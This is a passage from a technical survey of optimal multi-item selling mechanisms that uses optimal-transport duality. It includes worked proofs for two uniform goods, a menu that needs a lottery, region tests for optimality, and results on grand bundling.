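- The other is finite only if h(x, y) = ψ(y) − φ(x) for some increasing convex φ and ψ. It then equals the integral of ψ against the negative part of μ minus the integral of φ against the positive part. This encodes incentives and revenue.

The condition holds at the constant function h = 1, because every function that differs from it by less than 1 is positive and so satisfies the supply constraint. The theorem then implies that the two problems have equal values and that an optimal plan exists.

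There is still a mismatch, because this problem has two functions, φ on the positive mass and ψ on the negative mass, while a mechanism has only one utility function. Given φ, the lowest admissible ψ is

ψ̄(y) = max over x of (φ(x) − ‖x − y‖₁).

Daskalakis and colleagues show that ψ̄ can replace φ as well, and that it is increasing, convex and 1-Lipschitz, so it is the utility function of a mechanism. Convexity needs a proof because, for a fixed x, the expression in brackets is concave in y. If y lies halfway between y′ and y″, then for each x they construct points x′ and x″ in the box. The sum x′ + x″ is at least 2x in every coordinate, and the distances from x′ to y′ and from x″ to y″ add up to at most 2‖x − y‖₁. Because φ is increasing and convex, φ(x′) + φ(x″) ≥ 2φ(x). Together with the bound on the distances, this shows that ψ̄ is convex.

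The argument in Kleiner and Manelli's *Strong Duality in Monopoly Pricing* (2019) takes only about two pages. They write the seller's problem as a linear program that maximizes ∫ u dμ subject to Au ≤ b, where Au(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) and b(x, y) = ‖x − y‖₁. The dual of a finite linear program uses the transposed matrix. Here, the counterpart of the transpose maps a plan γ to γ₁ − γ₂, the difference between its marginals, so the transport problem can be derived without guessing.

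A textbook condition for equal values, that some feasible u satisfies the constraint with room to spare at every pair, fails here because both sides are zero when x = y. Kleiner and Manelli instead use a criterion due to Neil Gretsky, Joseph Ostroy and William Zame, based on how much the seller gains when the constraint is loosened by replacing b with a continuous function g that exceeds it by at most ε. If the gain is at most a constant times ε, the values agree and an optimal plan exists. If the gain grew like √ε, its rate at ε = 0 would be infinite, and no finite multiplier on the constraint could match it.

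To bound the gain, they repair any function ū that satisfies only the looser constraint:

u(x) = min over z of (ū(z) + ‖z − x‖₁).

The repaired function is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. It is convex because the expression in brackets is convex in z and x jointly, and it inherits monotonicity from ū. If z is the minimizing point for x, then

0 ≤ ū(x) − u(x) = ū(x) − ū(z) − ‖z − x‖₁ ≤ g(x, z) − b(x, z) ≤ ε.

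The repair therefore lowers utility by at most ε at any point, and revenue by at most ε times the total mass of μ, counting negative mass as positive. This total is 4 for one good whose value is uniform on [0, 1] and 6 for two such goods. This completes the proof that there is no gap.

Both proofs use the same, simpler argument to show that an optimal mechanism exists. The feasible utility functions, normalized to zero at the lowest type, are uniformly bounded and 1-Lipschitz. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, any sequence of them has a uniformly convergent subsequence, whose limit is also feasible. If the sequence's revenues approach the supremum, this limit therefore gives a mechanism that attains it.

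Kleiner and Manelli's argument requires μ only to be a finite signed measure, so it also covers a seller with a constant production cost per unit. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) reuses the linear-programming argument for a different constraint, with a new repair lemma, and *Bundling Complements* (2026) derives a transport duality from the same criterion of bounded gains.

Pramenković (2025), in *Weak Optimal Transport*, places the result in a wider theory where the cost of moving mass from x may depend on the whole distribution of its destinations. With one good, sweeping and transport combine into a single cost per unit of mass, equal to the amount, if any, by which the mean of its destinations falls below x. In the uniform example, the unit at 1 goes to destinations with mean 3/4, at a cost of 1/4, and the unit at 0 has zero cost. Pramenković proves that the functions in the dual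 of such a problem can always be taken to be convex if and only if spreading out the destinations never raises the cost.

### Duals that leave out convexity

The first transport duals for this problem did not allow spreading. In their earlier *Mechanism Design via Optimal Transport*, Daskalakis and colleagues dropped the requirement that u be convex and kept only the bounds on its slopes, which amount to

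u(x) − u(y) ≤ max{x₁ − y₁, 0} + … + max{xₙ − yₙ, 0}.

The right-hand side is then the transport cost. Moving mass up is free, moving it down costs the distance, and spreading it is not allowed. Having fewer free operations can raise the minimum cost, so that cost is still an upper bound on revenue but may not be tight. It equals the value of the relaxed problem, which imposes only part of incentive compatibility.

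Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2018), in *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*, also drop convexity, but their dual seeks one nonnegative function zⱼ per good and minimizes the sum of the integrals. For a single uniform good, z must rise from 0 at x = 0 to at least 1 at x = 1 with a slope of at most 2. The smallest possible area under z is 1/4, reached when z stays at 0 until x = 1/2 and then rises with slope 2. The value z(t) is the mass that passes down through t, which is g(t) in the proof for one good. Their version covers uniform values, which the earlier framework of Daskalakis and colleagues excluded by requiring the density to fall to zero at the top of its range.

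If a solution of the relaxed problem is convex, it is the utility function of a real mechanism, and the relaxation is exact. If no solution is convex, the relaxed problem's optimal value exceeds the optimal revenue. The table lists cases of both kinds, and all those with several goods assume independent values.

| Distribution of values | Bound from the relaxed dual |
|---|---|
| one good, regular | exact |
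| two goods, exponential with any rates | exact |
| up to six goods, uniform on [0, 1] | exact |
| two goods, uniform on [c, c + 1], c = 0 or c ≥ 0.092 | exact |
| two goods, uniform on [c, c + 1], 0 < c < 0.092 | too high, by at most about 0.075 percent |
| two goods, uniform on [4, 16] and [4, 7] | too high |
| one good, the irregular example below | too high by about 12 percent |

The gap for small c comes from *A Note on Selling Optimally Two Uniformly Distributed Goods* (Giannakopoulos, 2014). At c = 0.08, its formulas give a relaxed value of 0.65441, while the best mechanism, which sells only the grand bundle, earns 0.65433. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means that no relaxed dual solution can prove the grand bundle optimal there, even for two goods with the same uniform distribution.

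The larger gap appears in an example by Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias with a single good and F(x) = x(2.7x² − 5.6x + 3.9) on [0, 1]. Revenue R(c) from a posted price c peaks at 0.0846 for a price of 0.21, dips to 0.0549 at 0.56, and peaks again at 0.0654 for a price of 0.79. The relaxed solution gives the good to types between 0.21 and 0.56 and to types above 0.79. This would earn 0.0846 − 0.0549 + 0.0654 = 0.0951 if buyers told the truth. But buyers with values between 0.56 and 0.79 would report a lower value to get the good, a lie that convexity rules out.

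Spreading the mass removes the excess cost. The prices 0.40 and 0.79 earn the same revenue, and between them μ has positive mass in the lower part and negative mass in the upper part. Some of the positive mass can spread down to 0.40 while the rest spreads up and cancels the negative mass, leaving the mean unchanged. The transport step then doesn't have to move any mass through this interval, and the cost falls to 0.0846, the revenue of the best price. For a single good, this is the same correction as Myerson's "ironing", which flattens virtual values that fail to increase.

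### What the theorem provides

The duality result is really four results, and a change in the model can destroy some of them while others survive.

1. One convex function describes the whole mechanism. This is Rochet's characterization, which the duality theorem takes as its starting point. It depends on a single buyer with linear utility whose type is the list of values.
2. The highest revenue and the least transport cost are equal. Without this, a mechanism could be optimal and no plan, or sequence of plans, could prove it.
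3. Both optima exist. Equal values alone do not ensure this, since a sequence of ever better plans may have no best plan as its limit. In Pramenković's general setting, equality holds under weak conditions, but an optimal function on the dual side requires a cost that does not grow too fast and is mildly continuous.
4. Someone can write down a certificate. The theorem guarantees that an optimal plan exists for every optimal mechanism, but it contains no method for finding one. As Chen and Gui point out, one has to guess the swept measure and then solve a transport problem, both in several dimensions, and there is "no general recipe" for either step. It is sometimes enough to show that a suitable dual solution exists. In *Selling Two Goods Optimally*, Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2015) do this for a broad class of distributions with a max-flow min-cut argument, because they doubt that the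 solutions have a concise description at all.

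## Two optimal menus proved step by step

If the values of two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best menu offers each good alone for 2/3 and both for (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved this in 2006, before the transport duality existed. Daskalakis and colleagues give a short certificate of its optimality that does not require spreading mass. When the values are uniform on [4, 16] and [4, 7], the best menu contains a lottery, and the certificate must spread mass before transporting it.

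### Two goods uniform between 0 and 1

Picture the types as a unit square, with the value of good 1 increasing to the right and the value of good 2 increasing upward. Let p be the price of a single good and P the price of both. The menu divides the square into four regions:

- Types who buy only good 1 fill a rectangle at the lower right, where x₁ ≥ p and x₂ ≤ P − p.
- Types who buy only good 2 fill its mirror image at the upper left.
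- Types who buy nothing fill the lower left. Their region is a square of side p without its upper right corner, which the line x₁ + x₂ = P cuts off.
- Types who buy both fill the rest.

The measure μ has density −3 inside the square, density +1 on the top and right edges, and a point mass of +1 at the origin. For a menu with finitely many options, an optimal plan never moves mass between regions, so positive and negative mass must cancel within each region. This condition determines both prices.

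Start with the types who buy only good 1. Their rectangle has height P − p, so its edge carries mass P − p and its interior −3(1 − p)(P − p). These cancel only if p = 2/3. The region that buys nothing contains the unit of mass at the origin, so its area must be 1/3. The square has area 4/9, and the missing corner is a triangle with legs of length 4/3 − P. Therefore

4/9 − (4/3 − P)²/2 = 1/3,

which gives P = (4 − √2)/3. The remaining region then balances automatically, because the total mass is zero.

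| Purchase | Share of buyers | Positive mass | Negative mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| only good 1 | 0.065 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| only good 2 | 0.065 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| both goods | 0.536 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

Multiplying shares by prices gives a revenue of (12 + 2√2)/27, or about 0.549, compared with 0.544 for the best menu that sells only the bundle.

The transport plan treats each region separately. In the region where types buy nothing, the unit of positive mass at the origin spreads up and to the right, evenly across the region, and cancels the negative mass there. These moves have zero transport cost, and complementary slackness allows them where buyers get nothing.

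In the region where buyers get only good 1, each horizontal line has as much mass on the right edge as in the interior, since 3 · 1/3 = 1. The edge mass can move straight left because all these types receive good 1 for certain. In the region where buyers get only good 2, the mass on the top edge moves straight down for the same reason.

Types who buy both goods receive each for certain, so mass in their region may move left, down, or both. Mass from the top edge moves down and cancels the negative mass in the part of the region above height 2/3. Mass from the right edge between heights 0.195 and 2/3 moves left and cancels the negative mass directly beside it, as far as x₁ = 2/3. This leaves a triangle with area 1/9 and mass −1/3. The right edge above height 2/3 has mass 1/3, and every point of the triangle lies below it and to its left, so this mass can move to the triangle and cancel the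 remainder.

| Mass that moves | Direction | Amount | Average distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edges of the two single-good regions | straight left or down | 0.391 | 0.167 | 0.0651 |
| top edge, right of 0.195 | straight down | 0.805 | 0.167 | 0.1341 |
| right edge, from 0.195 to 2/3 | straight left | 0.471 | 0.167 | 0.0786 |
| right edge, above 2/3 | left and down | 0.333 | 0.814 | 0.2714 |

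The costs add up to 0.5492, or exactly (12 + 2√2)/27. This equals the menu's revenue, so the menu is optimal.

The same construction works if the values have different ranges. Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari (2016), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer*, carry it out for values uniform on [0, b₁] and [0, b₂]. If neither range is more than twice as long as the other, the single prices are 2b₁/3 and 2b₂/3, and both goods together cost (2(b₁ + b₂) − √(2b₁b₂))/3. If b₁ is more than twice b₂, the seller does not offer good 1 alone. With b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1, for example, the menu is good 2 for 2/3 or both goods for 11/6.

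### A menu that needs a lottery

Now let the value of good 1 be uniform on [4, 16] and that of good 2 on [4, 7], again independently. The best menu offers good 2 together with a half chance of good 1 for 8, or both goods for certain for 12. The buyer's utility is

u(x) = max{0, x₁/2 + x₂ − 8, x₁ + x₂ − 12}.

Upgrading from the lottery to both goods costs 4 and is worth x₁/2, so types with x₁ ≥ 8 buy both. The other types buy the lottery if x₁/2 + x₂ ≥ 8. The types that buy nothing form a triangle with corners (4, 4), (8, 4) and (4, 6). One ninth of buyers buy nothing, two ninths buy the lottery and two thirds buy both goods. Revenue is therefore 8 · 2/9 + 12 · 2/3 = 88/9, or about 9.78.

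The transformed measure has a point mass of +1 at (4, 4) and density −1/12 in the interior. Its density per unit length is 7/36 on the top edge, 4/9 on the right edge, and −1/9 on the left and bottom edges.

| Purchase | Positive mass | Negative mass |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 at the corner | 1/3 interior, 2/9 left edge, 4/9 bottom edge |
| lottery | 7/9 top edge | 2/3 interior, 1/9 left edge |
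| both goods | 14/9 top edge, 4/3 right edge | 2 interior, 8/9 bottom edge |

Positive and negative mass balance in all three regions. For the types who buy nothing, the unit of mass at the corner again moves up and to the right at zero transport cost. In the region that buys both goods, the mass on the top edge moves down to fill a strip 7/3 deep. Mass on the right edge below this strip moves left to fill a block 16/3 wide. The rest of the right edge's mass, 28/27, moves left and down onto what remains, a small rectangle with mass −4/27 and the bottom edge with mass −24/27. These moves have a total transport cost of 9.

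In the lottery region, mass may move straight down, but it can move horizontally only by spreading, because good 1 comes with probability 1/2. Moving the top edge straight down doesn't work, because the vertical lines do not balance. The line at x₁ has 7/36 at the top and (x₁/2 − 1)/12 below it, which leaves a surplus of

(20/3 − x₁)/24.

This is positive to the left of 20/3 and negative to the right. The left edge also has a negative mass of 1/9, and nothing above it cancels that mass because the corner (4, 7) has no point mass.

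Sweeping solves this problem. The surplus to the left of 20/3 is 4/27, at an average x₁ of 44/9. The shortage is 3/27 on the left edge, where x₁ = 4, plus 1/27 between 20/3 and 8, where x₁ averages 68/9. The whole shortage therefore also averages 44/9, so the plan can spread the surplus along the top edge without changing its mean, sending three quarters left to the corner and one quarter to the right. Because u is linear across the lottery region, this leaves the integral of u unchanged. Every vertical line then balances, and the mass moves straight down at a cost of 7/9. The total cost is 9 + 7/9 = 88/9, which equals the revenue.

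The menu needs a lottery because the surplus has to move both left and right. If the seller offered these types good 2 alone, mass in their region could move right at no transport cost, but no operation could lower its average x₁, so nothing could fill the left edge. If the seller offered them only the bundle, mass could move left at a positive transport cost, but its average x₁ could not rise. At the best price for the bundle alone, about 10.91, the left edge has room for a mass of only 0.01, while the first unit of length on the top edge has a surplus of about 0.145.

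The economic reason is that every buyer values good 1 at 4 or more. Selling good 2 alone wastes this value, while selling both goods cheaply to buyers with low values would tempt those with high values. A half chance of good 1 recovers some of the lost value and is less tempting than the whole good. The seller gains a little under one percent from it:

| Menu | Revenue |
|---|---|
| good 1 for 8, good 2 for 4 | 9.33 |
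| both goods for 10.91 | 9.63 |
| good 2 for 5.49, both goods for 11.94 | 9.70 |
| the lottery for 8, both goods for 12 | 9.78 |

The probability of 1/2 also follows from balance conditions. Suppose the lottery delivers good 1 with probability a. For a small change in its price to have no first-order effect on revenue, the region's total mass must be zero. The seller can also raise a and adjust the price so that types with x₁ = 4 are as well off as before. This adds utility in proportion to x₁ − 4, so the integral of x₁ − 4 against μ over the region must be zero too. That is the equal-means condition which makes the spreading possible. Let the lottery region start at height 4 + p on the left edge and have width m. The two conditions give

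m = 16(3 − p)/(3p − 2) and a = (3p − 2)²/(32(3 − p)).

Balancing the region of types that buy nothing gives a third equation, whose solution is p = 2. Then m = 4 and a = 1/2. Type (4, 6) must be indifferent between buying the lottery and buying nothing, so the lottery's price is 4 · 1/2 + 6 = 8.

### A recipe for finding menus

Daskalakis and colleagues found their menus by "reverse-engineering" the duality theorem, and they turned this experience into a procedure for two goods:

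1. On each vertical line, find the height above which the net mass is zero. These heights form a curve s₁(x₁). Do the same on horizontal lines to obtain s₂(x₂).
2. Draw a line x₁ + x₂ = P, and choose P so that the region below this line and both curves has total mass zero. These types buy nothing.
3. Read off the menu. Types above the curve s₁ get good 2 for certain and good 1 with probability −s₁′(x₁), at a price of s₁(x₁) − x₁s₁′(x₁). Types to the right of the curve s₂ get the mirror image, and types beyond the line get both goods for P.
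4. Check that the region that buys nothing is convex, and that a plan can cancel the mass in each region using only moves that the allocation there permits. The last check amounts to a dominance condition on μ for each region.

In the first example, both curves are flat at 2/3, so the seller offers no lotteries. If each value instead has density 2(1 − x), the first curve is s₁(x₁) = (2 − 3x₁)/(4 − 5x₁), which bends downward and meets the line, with P ≈ 0.5535, at x₁ ≈ 0.062. Up to there, the curve has a different slope at each point, so each point yields a different lottery. But the lotteries differ only slightly, with the chance of getting good 1 rising from 0.125 to about 0.147 along the curve and the price rising from 0.500 to about 0.501.

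Step 4 is necessary because balanced mass alone does not make a menu optimal. If the seller of the two uniform goods on [0, 1] offers only the bundle, its best price is √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. The types who buy nothing have area 1/3, so both regions balance. But near the upper left corner, the top edge has one unit of mass per unit of length, with only about 3 · 0.184 = 0.55 below it. The excess would have to move right, which is not allowed in a region where both goods are sold. Selling good 2 alone to the types near this corner removes the problem and raises revenue.

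Step 1 fails if the lowest value of a good is positive. The left edge then contains only negative mass, so no height balances it, and one must choose a swept measure first. For the ranges [4, 16] and [4, 7], Daskalakis and colleagues added a point mass at the upper left corner and a linear density along the top edge. Thirumulanathan and colleagues tried the same shape with unknown coefficients for uniform values on arbitrary rectangles. They had reason to expect it to work because Gregory Pavlov had solved the case of equal ranges by another method, and the lottery regions in his solution have straight boundaries. Requiring zero mass and zero mean gives polynomial equations of degree at most four. When these have no valid solution, they use a variant of the swept measure or a simpler menu.

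They solved every rectangle this way and found eight kinds of optimal menu, none with more than four options including buying nothing. In some of them, every buyer buys something. For example, if the value of good 1 is still uniform on [4, 16] and the range of good 2 still has length 3 but starts at 13.5 or higher, the seller offers good 2 at its lowest value, so everyone buys it, and sells good 1 separately for 8.

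For uniform values, one could also search for the optimal menu directly. Earlier work had shown that it needs at most two lotteries and the bundle, which leaves two probabilities and three prices to choose. Thirumulanathan and colleagues point out that revenue is not a concave function of these five numbers, and that the first-order conditions differ from one kind of menu to another. A solution to them might therefore be only a local maximum, but a transport plan of equal value proves that the menu is optimal.

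The procedure gives no rule for choosing a swept measure when the simple curves fail. In the cases above, the guess came from an earlier solution or from working backward from the slackness conditions. For a new distribution, there may be no such example to follow.

### Deriving a menu from price changes

Chen and Gui work directly with the seller's prices instead of guessing a swept measure. Their first-order condition for an optimal menu is that a small change in the price of any option buyers purchase must not raise revenue. Apart from the boundary cases described earlier, this makes the mass of each region zero. Their second-order condition covers options that nobody purchases. Cutting the price of such an option until a few buyers switch to it must not raise revenue either. This condition detects offers that are missing from the menu.

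The main results for additive goods assume two goods with values in [0, 1], a symmetric distribution, and a transformed measure whose interior density is negative. Every option that buyers choose in an optimal symmetric menu then includes at least one good for certain. By symmetry, it is enough to study types above the diagonal, who buy good 2 and receive good 1 with some probability q. On the vertical line at x₁, the buyers lie between some lowest point and the top edge. For uniform values, raising the price for them increases revenue if the lowest point is below 2/3 and reduces it if it is above.

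The optimal menu for two uniform goods follows in three steps:

1. Some buyers must purchase both goods. Near x₁ = 1, the part of each vertical line above the diagonal is very short, so raising prices there reduces revenue and lowering them increases it. If nobody bought the bundle, the seller could gain by making it slightly cheaper.
2. No lottery has 0 < q < 1. Suppose that one sells to types on an interval of x₁. At either end of the interval, the lowest buyer must be at or below 2/3, since otherwise the seller could gain by adding a slightly different lottery for the types near that end. Between the ends, the lowest point falls in a straight line and, if it reaches the diagonal, follows it upward. It therefore stays below 2/3 in between, and a higher price for the lottery would raise revenue. A continuum of lotteries would need the lowest point to be exactly 2/3 throughout, but such a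 flat boundary means q = 0.
3. The only options left are good 2 alone and both goods. The first-order condition sets the price of good 2 at 2/3. For the bundle, it puts the switch from good 2 to both goods at x₁ = (2 − √2)/3, so the bundle costs 2/3 + (2 − √2)/3 = (4 − √2)/3.

An optimal menu exists, and only this one satisfies the necessary conditions, so it is optimal. The proof uses no transport plan and no prior assumption about the menu's form.

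Chen and Gui object that transport has no general recipe and so mainly certifies menus one already has in mind. This is fair when the curve s₁ has the wrong shape to be the boundary of a menu, but too strong when the procedure above works. Daskalakis and colleagues compute s₁ from the density in step 1, and it is the same curve as Chen and Gui's threshold, the height at which the effect of a price change switches sign. Thirumulanathan and colleagues also used duality to discover menus that nobody had conjectured.

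In such cases, the price conditions still show the menu's form. If the threshold curve is convex, for example, the optimal menu has at most three options besides buying nothing, namely both goods and two mirror-image lotteries. The convex case includes independent values with density proportional to (1 + x)^(−η) on [0, 1], for η between 0 and 3. In Chen and Gui's simulations, the seller uses lotteries when η is small and sells only the bundle once η exceeds about 2.8.

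That menu has three unknowns (the lottery's probability, its price and the price of the bundle), but the first-order conditions for price changes supply only two equations. Chen and Gui take the third from the complementary slackness conditions of the transport problem. This equation requires the mass in the lottery region to have zero mean as well as zero total, as in the example with [4, 16] and [4, 7]. Their general test of whether a candidate menu is optimal also comes from complementary slackness, with convex dominance reduced from two dimensions to one.

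## Conditions under which a proposed menu is optimal

An optimal transport plan for a finite menu never moves mass between regions, so Daskalakis and colleagues could test optimality separately in each region without constructing a plan.

### One condition for each option

Take a menu with finitely many options, each of which attracts buyers with positive probability. Buying nothing counts as an option. Let R be the region of types who choose an option that delivers good i with probability qᵢ and costs t. A test function for R is a convex function h of the type that obeys one restriction for each good:

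| Probability qᵢ of receiving good i | As the value of good i rises, h |
|---|---|
| 0 | never falls |
| strictly between 0 and 1 | may rise or fall |
| 1 | never rises |

The menu is optimal if and only if, in every region R,

∫_R h dμ ≤ 0 for every test function h.

The constants 1 and −1 are test functions in every region, so the total mass of each region must be zero. If a region's option delivers good 1 with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then x₁ and −x₁ are also test functions, so the integral of x₁ over the region must be zero. These two balance conditions determined the probability of 1/2 for good 1 with the ranges [4, 16] and [4, 7].

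A version of Strassen's theorem implies that the condition holds exactly when the positive mass in R can be turned into the negative mass using only the movements that complementary slackness allows in R.

### Why the test is exact

Suppose every region passes the test. Let u* be the utility function of the menu and u that of any other mechanism. In each region R, u* equals the linear function q·x − t, so h(x) = u(x) − (q·x − t) is convex. The slope of h in the value of good i is the other mechanism's probability of delivering good i minus qᵢ. This slope is nonnegative if qᵢ = 0 and nonpositive if qᵢ = 1, so h is a test function. Hence ∫ (u − u*) dμ ≤ 0 over each region, and summing over the regions shows that the other mechanism yields no more revenue than the menu.

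Suppose the test fails in some region R, for a test function h with bounded slopes. The seller can replace q·x − t with q·x − t + εh(x) for a small ε > 0 and keep all the other options. The new utility function is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex. Its slopes stay between 0 and 1, because h does not fall in the value of a good allocated with probability 0 or rise in the value of a good allocated with probability 1. Utility changes by εh inside R and stays the same elsewhere, except in a strip along the border of R whose width shrinks with ε. If μ puts no mass on the border, revenue changes by ε∫_R h dμ plus a term of smaller order. Revenue therefore rises for small ε, so the original menu was not optimal.

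Daskalakis and colleagues prove this second direction using the dual problem. They start from an optimal plan and show that any mass leaving a region, by sweeping or by transport, could only land on the region's border. They then add up the mass of all regions to show that no mass leaves any region and that an optimal menu never has mass on its borders.

The seller can also use a test function that fails to find an option to add to the menu. For two goods uniform on [0, 1], take the best menu that offers only the bundle. Over the region where buyers choose the bundle, the test function max{0.3 − x₁, 0} has a positive integral of 0.0067. Adding ε times this function to the buyers' utility amounts to offering a new option that gives good 2 for certain and good 1 with probability 1 − ε, at a discount of 0.3ε. For small ε, this raises revenue by about 0.0067ε.

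### The grand bundle

If the seller offers only the grand bundle, at price p, there are two regions and two conditions:

- Among the types who cannot afford the bundle, ∫ h dμ ≤ 0 for every increasing convex h.
- Among the types who buy it, ∫ h dμ ≤ 0 for every decreasing convex h.

The condition for buyers is second-order stochastic dominance, which means that every increasing concave function has at least as large an integral over the positive mass as over the negative mass.

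The condition for non-buyers is often much easier to check than the condition for buyers. If the only positive mass in the non-buyers' region is the unit at the lowest type, as in both worked examples, the condition holds whenever the region's total mass is zero.

### Many goods with values between c and c + 1

Let n independent goods have values uniform on [c, c + 1]. The transformed measure has a unit of mass at the lowest corner of the cube, −(n + 1) in the interior, −c on each lower face and c + 1 on each upper face. Daskalakis and colleagues proved two results about this family that seem to pull in opposite directions:

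- For every n, the grand bundle is optimal once c is large enough.
- For every c, the grand bundle is not optimal once n is large enough.

For two goods with independent values uniform on [c, c+1], Pavlov's solution shows that selling only the bundle is optimal when c is at least about 0.077. The best bundle price is then 2c + k, where k solves 2ck + 3k²/2 = 1, the condition that the non-buyers' region has zero net mass under the transformed measure. At c = 1, k is about 0.39 and 7.5 percent of buyers refuse. At c = 10, k is about 0.05 and one buyer in 800 refuses.

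For n goods and large c, the proof again starts from the large negative mass on the lower faces. A tiny corner of the cube contains enough of it to cancel the unit of positive mass at the lowest type, so nearly everyone buys. Among the buyers, most of the positive mass on the upper faces moves down and cancels the negative mass on the lower faces. The rest lies near the top corner, where every value exceeds c + 3/4, and must cancel the negative mass in the interior. The mean of that interior mass is close to the centre of the cube, where every value is c + 1/2, so the remaining positive mass can move down to the mean and then spread out.

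For fixed c and large n, suppose the bundle were optimal at some price p. If p were above nc + 1, some types who value good 1 at its maximum of c + 1 would not buy the bundle. These types lie on an upper face, where mass is positive. For small δ, the test function max{x₁ − (c + 1 − δ), 0} is positive only near this face, and its integral is positive. The seller would therefore gain by offering a small chance of good 1 at a price close to c + 1 per unit of probability.

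If p were at most nc + 1, the non-buyers' only positive mass would be the unit at the lowest corner. Their negative mass would be at most

(n + 1)/n! + nc/(n − 1)!,

because a corner of the unit cube cut off at distance 1 has volume 1/n!, and its share of each lower face has area 1/(n − 1)!. For large n this sum is below 1, and the region cannot balance.

The two results are consistent because the c needed for bundling grows with n. By the last argument, the grand bundle can be optimal only if the sum above is at least 1. This gives a lower bound on c for each number of goods:

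| Number of goods | Bundling requires c of at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 4.56 |
| 6 | 19.8 |
| 10 | about 36,300 |

If values lie between 10 and 11, for instance, the grand bundle cannot be optimal for six or more goods.

Hart and Nisan recall that, as the number of independent and identically distributed goods grows, selling only the grand bundle extracts almost all of the buyers' surplus, because the total value of the goods becomes nearly certain. Few buyers refuse the bundle, but the seller can still earn something from those among them who value one good very highly, so selling only the bundle can fall slightly short of optimal.

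Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2025), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, go beyond uniform values but assume that each good has only finitely many possible values. For any independent goods of this kind, they prove that the grand bundle is optimal after a large enough constant c is added to every value, and they give explicit bounds on c. Because each good has finitely many values, the type with the lowest value for every good has positive probability. When c is large, losing this type as a buyer costs the seller more than a higher price could bring in, so the seller sells everything to everyone. With a continuous distribution, the lowest type has probability zero, so this argument fails. For continuous independent values on [c, c + 1], they prove that bundling comes within any given ε of the optimum when c is large enough.

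### Raising the values of only one good

Raising the values of one good but not the other leads to selling the goods separately instead. Thirumulanathan (2026) considers two goods with independent values whose densities are positive, continuously differentiable and never decreasing in *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting*. The densities keep their shape as the lower ends of their ranges, c₁ and c₂, increase.

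The results depend on whether a seller offering each good alone would serve every buyer. The seller would do so when the virtual value is nonnegative even at the lowest value, cᵢ, which means that cᵢ times the density at cᵢ is at least 1.

- If this holds for both goods, the grand bundle is optimal.
- If it fails for good 1 and c₂ is high enough, separate sale is optimal. The seller offers good 2 at its lowest value, so that everyone buys it, and good 1 at the price that would be best if it were the only good.

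For uniform ranges of length 1, the grand bundle is optimal if c₁ and c₂ are both at least 1. Separate sale is optimal if c₁ is below 1 and c₂ is at least 2/(1 − c₁)², a threshold that tends to infinity as c₁ approaches 1.

Bundling helps when both goods would otherwise sell at their lowest values. In the uniform case, raising the price of one good by a small amount k above its lowest value loses a share k of buyers. Raising the bundle price by k above the lowest total value loses only a share k²/2, because only buyers with low values for both goods refuse. But if the best price for good 1 alone already turns many buyers away, bundling would also keep some of them from buying good 2, which everyone values highly.

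The region test explains the threshold for c₂. Let good 1 be uniform on [0, 1] and good 2 on [c₂, c₂ + 1]. Under separate sale, the half of buyers with x₁ below 1/2 receive only good 2. The unit of mass at the lowest type may therefore move right but not up, so only negative mass on the lower edge can cancel it. The lower edge of this region has mass −c₂/2, which is enough to cancel the unit only if c₂ is at least 2.

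With other densities, Thirumulanathan's threshold can be higher than necessary. In an example with two linear densities and c₁ = 0, the formula gives about 3.15, but separate sale is already optimal at c₂ = 3.

Selling the items separately is also optimal for some decreasing densities. For example, if the two values have density 1/(2√x) on [0, 1] and [9, 16] respectively, the optimal prices are 4/9 and 9. The proof requires the transformed measure to have no positive density in the interior. Shifting a decreasing density far enough upward violates this condition, because the term −∇f·x grows with x. In this example, the proof still applies as the second density shifts upward, until the lower end of its range reaches 45. Thirumulanathan also gives a counterexample showing that the result does not extend to all distributions.

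In the only three-good case worked out so far, the buyer's values for two goods are uniform on [0, 1] and the value for the third is uniform on [c₃, c₃ + 1], with c₃ ≥ 3. The optimal menu sells the third good at price c₃ and uses the optimal two-good menu for the others. Thirumulanathan conjectures that this pattern holds generally.

### The Straight-Jacket Auction

If all values are uniform on [0, 1], the grand bundle is never optimal for two or more goods. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias proposed a menu without lotteries for this case, which they named the Straight-Jacket Auction. The price depends only on how many goods the buyer takes. Write p_r for the price of any r of the n goods. The seller sets p₁ first, then p₂, and so on. At each step, p_r is chosen so that a buyer who could choose only among r of the goods would buy nothing with probability

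1 − r/(n + 1).

This rule balances mass among types who value the other n − r goods at zero. Each of the r upper faces contributes 1, and the types who buy something contribute −(n + 1) times their volume.

For two goods, the rule gives the prices derived earlier, 2/3 for one and (4 − √2)/3 for both. For three goods, the prices are 0.75 for one, about 1.146 for two and about 1.226 for all three, so a buyer of two goods can add the third for only about 0.08.

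Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias proved that this menu is optimal for up to six goods and conjectured that it is optimal for any number. Exact solutions had previously been known only for up to three goods. Their proof uses the relaxed dual without convexity, whose exact solution is hard to write down because the optimal revenue involves roots of polynomials of degree n. They showed that approximate complementary slackness is enough, which let them replace the continuous dual problem with finite matching problems. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, October 2026) still gave six as the largest number of goods with a proof that the menu is optimal.

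### When no finite menu is optimal

The region test applies only to finite menus, but for some distributions no finite menu is optimal. One is the distribution from the earlier example, in which each value has the beta density 2(1 − x) on [0, 1]. For two goods, Daskalakis and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for optimality that also covers infinite menus.

The condition covers the menus that the recipe for two goods produces. In such a menu, each type's utility is its ℓ₁ distance from Z, the set of types who buy nothing. If Z is convex and contains all types below any of its members, some IC and IR mechanism gives every type this utility.

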